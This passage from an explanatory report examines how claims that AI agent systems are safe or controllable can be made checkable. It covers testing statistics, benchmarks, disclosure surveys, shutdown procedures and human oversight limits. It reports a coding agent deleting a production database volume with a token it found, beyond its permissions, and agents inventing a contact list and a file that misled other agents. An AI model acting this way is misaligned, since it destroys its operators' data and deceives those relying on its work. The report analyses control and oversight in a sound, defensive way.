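| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed fields | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
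| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed fields, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The first row probably understates how often the agents agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three negotiations recorded as failures and found that two were agreements their software had missed. They consider the smaller spread of results with checking their most robust finding. The evidence is fairly convincing for the smaller model, but with 30 runs, the difference for Llama 4 Scout could be chance. Checking hardly affected the average, and most agreements stayed well short of the best one.

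A second experiment shows that a valid theorem about the best policy may not describe what a model does. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than bid its true value. Llama 4 Scout, playing a bidder with a value of 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 runs. Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid anywhere from 75 to 100. The item still went to the right bidder every time, because even 75 was enough to win, so the outcomes alone would not have revealed that Llama 3.1 8B rarely bid its true value.

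In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only one of 24 runs. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the difficulty of the task and a flaw in their set-up both contributed. They also acknowledge that their program cannot detect manipulation in messages that follow the format. Similarly, the checker's message "invoice 17, matches order: yes" can follow the format and still be false.

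### Building from limited specialists

Agents might be easier to verify if each could do less. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) propose building capable systems from specialist agents with deliberate limits on their information, tools, computing resources or abilities. They argue that the verifier then checks a narrow contract for each agent rather than one global property of an opaque model. Each contract states what the agent may receive and return, which tools and data it may use, and what records it must keep.

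In the invoice system, the reader could have access to emails but not to the bank, and the payer's only input could be a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount passed on by the reader. A verifier could prove from the scaffold alone that no sentence from a supplier's email enters the payer's context. This would block one way for false claims to spread, though the amount could still be wrong.

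This works because the limits are in ordinary code. Hyland and colleagues also want to limit the models' own abilities, partly because they expect narrow models to be less able to scheme. They may be right, but a developer can only test whether a model lacks an ability, not prove it by reading a permission list. A specialist that answers only "matches" or "does not match" is a better candidate for neural-network verification because it has only two possible outputs. The verifier would still need a precise definition of a correct match.

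One objection is that a group of simple agents may behave in ways that nobody predicted from its members. Hyland and colleagues reply that people can at least read and monitor the messages between agents, which is harder to do with the inside of a large network. This reply holds only while the messages remain readable. A second objection is that some tasks, such as open-ended research, need general ability, and Hyland and colleagues would allow more general agents for these. A third is that useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate. They would separate roles instead, with one agent proposing an action and another approving it.

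An orchestrator with access to everything would recreate the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid, so Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting it too, or using several that check each other. They accept that coordination has drawbacks and that a single model will sometimes be better. They argue for a research programme and report no measurements, so it is still unclear how much ability a system loses when its parts are narrow enough to verify. The contracts also need to cover the group, as the example of ten payers with one account showed.

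### What failure-free tests can establish

For questions that no proof covers, such as how often the system pays a false invoice, the company has to rely on testing. Suppose the system fails on a proportion p of invoices. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 runs without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

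| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 runs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

At 200 invoices a day, 3,000 perfect tests are still compatible with a bad payment every five days, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. A single failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630.

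The runs also have to be independent. If the testers run the same 30 invoices 100 times each, the 3,000 results still cover only 30 cases. With a fully reproducible model, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would be about 1 in 10. Running the tests on many copies of one model does not solve this, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the developers change the prompt or the provider changes the model, the old results no longer directly apply.

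Finally, the test invoices have to resemble the ones the system will receive. This condition is the hardest to meet when someone is trying to deceive the system. A fraudster doesn't send typical invoices, and will send more of any kind that gets paid. If the system fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary invoices in testing, its failure rate in use could be much higher.

A proof about the guard holds whatever suppliers send, so the company can combine it with test results. If 3,000 typical invoices of up to 1,000 each produce no bad payments in testing, the company should expect at most about 100 bad payments over 100,000 similar invoices, with a total loss of no more than 100,000. If a fraudster causes more than 100 bad payments, the guard still prevents any single unapproved payment from exceeding 1,000, and a verified daily budget would limit the total.

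## What do claims that agents are safe or controllable cover?

The company can now support two statements about its invoice system. The guard lets through no unapproved payment over 1,000, and bad payments are rare on invoices like those in its tests. "Our agents are safe" is a much broader claim, and it could be about any of four things:

- the model, which testers examine by giving it text and reading its replies
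- the model with its scaffold, which adds particular prompts, tools and permissions
- one deployment, where that agent works with a company's own data, accounts and staff
- the population that the deployment joins, including agents that suppliers run

### Why a result may not carry over

A model that refuses to discuss fraud might still request a fraudulent payment once it has a payment tool. *ToolRosetta* (2026), a paper on guards for tool calls, cites another 2026 paper with the general claim in its title, *Mind the gap: Text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety in LLM agents*. One reason, according to Leon Staufer, a Cambridge researcher quoted in Free Malaysia Today, is that safety-relevant behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model.

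Results also depend on whether an agent has a safe way to do what the user asked. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), frontier models, the most advanced group, acted unsafely in 5.4 to 7.4 per cent of cases with a safe route and 26.8 to 40.0 per cent of cases without one. All 20 models did worse without a safe route, and this was still true in 408 closely matched pairs of cases. A developer who tested an agent only where it had a safe route might report a failure rate of 6 per cent, while a customer whose systems lack that route might see 30 per cent.

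A deployment can also contain dangers that no test of the model would reveal. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database and the backups in April 2026. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, and did so with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. A safety test of Opus 4.6 could not have shown that PocketOS had left such a token where the agent could find it.

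The population of agents can change even if the company changes nothing. Suppose people at the suppliers wrote every email while the company was testing its system. If one supplier later has an agent write its emails, the tests don't cover how that agent and the company's agent affect each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations may wrongly treat such a system as entirely their own.

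### The AI Agent Index

The most detailed survey of what developers disclose is by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They began with 95 candidate products and kept 30. They did not choose among the existing definitions of an agent, but combined properties from earlier work into four requirements:

- Autonomy: the product can do most of a task by itself, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
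- Goal complexity: it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions.
- Interaction with its environment: it can choose tools and change things on a computer.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to be important, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and suitable for general tasks. The 30 products are 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 business platforms for building agents.

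Staufer and colleagues recorded what the developers had made public by the end of 2025. They found that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. These figures measure disclosure, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing would be among the 25. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four made substantive comments.

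#### What other definitions would do to the figures

The count of 25 products without safety results depends on a rule that tests of the underlying model alone don't count as tests of the agent. The paper describes only two products as having a dedicated system card, which is a developer's report on a system's capabilities and risks. If only those cards counted, 28 of the 30 products would lack safety results. Seven products come from leading AI companies that publish system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. If those cards counted for all seven, at most 23 products would lack results. If any published result for the underlying model counted, almost none would, because nearly all the products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

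The rule is also hard to apply consistently. Elsewhere, the paper lists Claude Code among four products with agent-specific system cards, but its entry relies on a section about misuse by agents in the system card for a model, Opus 4.5.

The figure for outside testing is similarly ambiguous. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party tests for only three of the 30 products. Of the other 27, 23 have no information about such testing. HubSpot's agent builder may be one of the remaining four, since a security firm tested it but HubSpot gives no method or results.

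A stricter definition of "agent" might exclude the 13 business platforms, because customers typically use them to build workflows with some agent-like steps. Between 12 and 17 of the 17 remaining products would then have no internal safety results. The number is probably close to 12, because the business platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security, so nearly all of them probably lack such results. Excluding them would probably lower the share of products without results from 83 per cent to about 71 per cent.

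A looser definition could change the figure far more. If all 95 candidates counted, between 25 and 90 could lack results, because nobody recorded what the other 65 disclosed. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems under broader criteria. A change in percentages between the two editions could therefore reflect which products were included rather than a change in what developers disclose.

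### What agent-safety benchmarks measure

*Agent-SafetyBench* (2024) reported that none of the 16 agents it tested scored 60 per cent or higher for safety. The agents used older models, such as Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. *AURA-Eval*, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* and *GuardianAgentBench* (all 2026) give more recent results.

| Benchmark | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-SafetyBench* | 16 | All safety scores below 60% |
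| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | 12 | Attacks succeeded about half the time against five of the models |
| *GuardianAgentBench* | 6 | Best overall accuracy 74.8 |
| *AURA-Eval* | 20 | Unsafe actions in 16.9% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 52.0% for models with public weights |

*GuardianAgentBench* is the nearest successor to the older test. It has 580 scenarios and uses frameworks that companies can use in products. But the two benchmarks score different things, so the gap between 60 and 74.8 does not measure progress. Developers have also released stronger models since.

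Each of these scores depends on the mix of cases. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 6 per cent of cases with a safe route and 30 per cent of cases without one. Its overall rate is 18 per cent if half the cases have a safe route, but 8.4 per cent if nine in ten do. A company would need to know which mix is closer to its own work.

In such benchmarks, "16 agents" usually means 16 models. For example, *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested seven models in one scaffold, OpenHands, on the same 356 tasks. With a second scaffold, it could have reported on 14 agents. A company that runs one of these models with its own prompts and tools has an agent that the benchmark did not test.

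A better safety score might also show only that a model is more capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) investigates this by re-running four safety benchmarks and comparing the scores with those from two general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Such comparisons rest on little evidence, because each model provides only one data point. The paper has results for 19 models on AgentHarm and only five on AgentDojo, the two benchmarks that require models to use tools directly.

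### Four meanings of control

People who say that agents are under control may mean that someone can stop them, steer them while they work, limit what they can do, or trace an action to someone responsible. A system can allow any one of these without the others.

Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others had none, although they act autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Some products were harder to steer than to stop. For example, users of Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, could not easily intervene between giving it a task and getting the result.

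Limits on permissions work even when nobody is watching. Someone at PocketOS might have stopped the coding agent if they had seen what it was about to do, but a token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the deletion even if nobody had seen. Tracing helps only after an agent has acted. In the invoice system, all three roles log in to the accounting software with the same password, so nobody can tell from its log which one acted.

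#### What it takes to stop an agent

Suppose the company adds an orchestrator that starts ten payers, leaves messages in the shared store, and holds a credential for the bank. If a manager presses "stop" and the scaffold ends the orchestrator's loop, much of the system may still be active.

| What remains | What could still happen | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment request already sent | The bank completes the transfer | Cancel it, if the bank still can |
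| The ten payers | They keep paying invoices | Send each one a shutdown signal |
| Messages in the shared store | Another agent acts on them | Withdraw them or block access |
| Emails to suppliers | The suppliers' agents act on them | Ask the suppliers to ignore them |
| The bank credential | Any program with a copy uses it | Revoke it at the bank |
| A rule that starts an agent when an email arrives | A new orchestrator starts | Switch off the rule |

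Reid and colleagues recommend "recursive shutdown", in which an orchestrator that is shutting down sends its sub-agents a signal to shut down too. In case the signal fails, they suggest giving each agent a time limit and capping how many can run at once. An agent with a one-hour limit could still make many payments within that hour.

A message can keep affecting agents after it is sent. In the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent then created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Stopping o3 would not have deleted the file. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent's work also continued after it had handed its notes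 to another.

If an engineer shuts down the payers one by one before revoking the bank credential, any that are still running can keep paying or start new agents. Revoking the credential first prevents new payments, even by agents the engineer doesn't know about. But if the company's other software uses the same credential, revoking it also blocks legitimate payments, so a manager might hesitate. Giving the payers a separate credential would make the decision easier.

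If the company claims it can stop its agents, it should therefore specify who can do so, what must be true once they are stopped, and how long this may take. For example, it might claim that the engineer on duty can ensure within ten minutes that no agent is running, no message is waiting, and no agent's credential works. The company can test this claim with a drill.

### How many agents can a person oversee?

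Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can keep agents accurate and well behaved only in small groups, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more agents than that, he says, no person or group of people could follow everything they do, and he wants to outlaw large swarms. The number is his rough judgement, and he cites no measurement for it.

Some evidence suggests that ten is already too many for close supervision. Alberto, in *How to Stop AI Agents From Frying Your Brain*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. People who used three or fewer agents at once reported being more productive, while those who used four or more reported brain fog and felt less productive. The amount of oversight the AI required was the strongest predictor of mental fatigue. But the answers are self-reported, and people who already have too much work may use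 more agents. Alberto also switches between counting agents and counting tools, so the threshold of four is uncertain.

Individual accounts are consistent with this. *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026) quotes Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work, who runs no more than two or three agents at once. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running between five and twenty agents and approving sales emails without really reading them.

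Two sources also give some data on the extra work of reviewing. In the column *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか*, the Japanese software engineer Takuya Oikawa (及川, 2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells analysis of engineering data. In teams that used AI heavily, accepted code changes rose by 98 per cent and review time by 91 per cent. If the second figure is for total time, reviewers spent about as long on each change as before; if it is for time per change, they spent nearly four times as long in total. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that managing agents, writing their standing instructions and checking their output grew from 10 to 22 per cent of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months, but warns against drawing a general rule from one company's data.

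None of these sources establishes a fixed limit, and there probably isn't one. The load depends on how many decisions each agent makes and how many of them a person checks. If each agent makes d decisions an hour, a person reviews a fraction f of them, and each review takes t minutes, then one person can oversee at most

60 / (d × f × t)

agents. The published figures for Anthropic's busiest platform implied about one decision per agent every 80 seconds, or 45 an hour. At two minutes a review, a person who checked everything could not keep up with even one such agent. Someone who checked one decision in a hundred could handle about 67.

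Davenport's number is therefore too generous if he means following everything the agents do, and too strict if people need to check only a few actions. Suppose one in ten of the invoice system's 200 daily invoices is over 1,000 and each approval takes three minutes. One person can then do the approvals in an hour a day, even though the three roles run 600 instances. That person doesn't check the other 180 invoices, so this works only if the guard and other checks are enough for those.

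The formula also assumes that reviewers stay attentive. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the system or pausing less important agents when requests exceed it. They also recommend adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. Over several weeks, the company could hide 50 false invoices among the approval requests on quiet days and another 50 on busy days. If staff rejected 48 on the quiet days but only 30 on the busy ones, the company would have evidence that its reviewers miss more errors when they are busy.

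### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Reid and colleagues wrote their 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, but it does not commit the government to any policy. They distinguish three situations by the rules that the agents share: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. The invoice company can shut down its own payer, and it can require a supplier by contract to shut down an agent on request. It can do little more than block messages from an unknown agent.

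Where organisations share rules, Reid and colleagues divide the controls among three places. Each organisation can filter incoming messages, limit its agents' permissions, and require a person's approval before an agent makes a commitment that is hard to reverse. The agreement between the organisations can define important terms, require joint tests, allow time for cancellation, and specify who settles disputes. Their shared infrastructure can enforce message formats, label data with its origin, and slow or pause all the agents if they use too much of a common resource.

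A correctly formatted message can still mislead if the sender and receiver define its terms differently. A supplier may call an invoice "authorised" when its own sales manager has signed it off, while the company being billed takes the word to mean that someone on its staff has approved the payment. Even if each agent follows its own organisation's definition, the company could break its payment rule.

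Some problems need monitoring across all the organisations involved because no single company has a reason to prevent them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms, which were not language models. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by roughly 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Each seller could have said truthfully that its software was doing as instructed, but a claim about one seller's agent would not have covered the harm to customers.

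The listed controls could help in principle, but their inclusion isn't evidence that they work in a particular system. There is also little experience to draw on. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents by mid-2026.

#### Identifiers and records

Reid and colleagues propose giving every running instance its own lasting identifier, linked to a named person who is accountable for it, so that actions can be traced. An identifier for the payer role would not show which of the 200 payer instances that run each day took an action. They also recommend giving agents their own permissions instead of shared accounts, and recording each agent's actions, messages and intermediate outputs. An entry in this record might show that payer instance 17 requested 800 for invoice 204, that the guard allowed it, and that the head of accounts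 is responsible for that instance.

Other organisations need a way to recognise the agent too. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 products published stable identifying text and network addresses for their web requests, while 6 presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check the signature against a published key. The signature proves which product sent the request, but it does not by itself show which customer was using it or whether that customer had authorised the action.

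An organisation cannot always tell from its records who was at fault. If ten agents together overdraw an account, the log may show that each stayed within its own limit. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable. In this example, that could be whoever manages the account.

### A claim that someone can check

Suppose the invoice company has grown and announces, "Our 1,000 agents are safe and under control." The table gives a version of this claim that an auditor could test.

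| Part of the claim | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Unit | Up to 1,000 instances of one named model version running at once, each handling one invoice |
| Boundary | The instances, scaffold, guard, budget program, approval record and bank connection, but not suppliers' agents |
| Actions | Payments from the company's account |
| Environment | Any incoming message for the two payment limits; invoices like those of the past six months for the error rate |
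| Property | No payment over 1,000 without a person's earlier approval of that invoice and amount; no more than 500,000 paid in a day; fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices paid wrongly |
| Evidence | A proof of the two payment limits, assuming that the guard and budget program control the only route to the bank; 3,000 independent tests without a bad payment for the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence |
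| Who can stop what | The finance manager on duty can revoke the bank credential within one minute, and the engineer on duty can end every instance within ten; neither can recall a completed transfer |

An auditor could look for a second route to the bank, repeat some of the tests, or ask for an unannounced shutdown drill. The company's claim clearly covers only payments, so it remains true even if a payer sends a supplier's bank details to the wrong person. Anyone worried about privacy would know to ask for a separate claim.

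In this version, the number of instances matters mainly for the shutdown, because ending 1,000 instances may take longer than ending ten. The payment limits hold for any number of instances, and the error rate is per invoice.

#### Whether the detail is worth the trouble

One objection is that such claims take a lot of work to prepare and are soon out of date. A provider may replace the model next month, and the company may add a tool the week after. Small firms often rent both the model and the scaffold, so they may be unable to learn all the details of either.

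The amount of detail can depend on what is at stake, and an agent that suggests meeting times does not need a proof. Different changes to the system also invalidate different parts of the claim. If the provider changes the model, the company has to repeat the 3,000 tests, but the proof about the guard still holds because it does not depend on the model. If someone adds another route to the bank, the proof no longer covers every payment, though the old tests may still be useful. The vague announcement goes out of date just as quickly, but nobody can tell when. A firm that rents its system can ask the supplier for the missing details or leave those parts out of its claim.

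The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents. Reid and colleagues point out that risk assessors have to approve systems whose possible activities nobody can list, and that many such systems never get past the experimental stage as a result. A company cannot specify correct behaviour for every task a general office assistant might take on, but it can still state which accounts the assistant can reach, how much the assistant can spend, and who can revoke its access.
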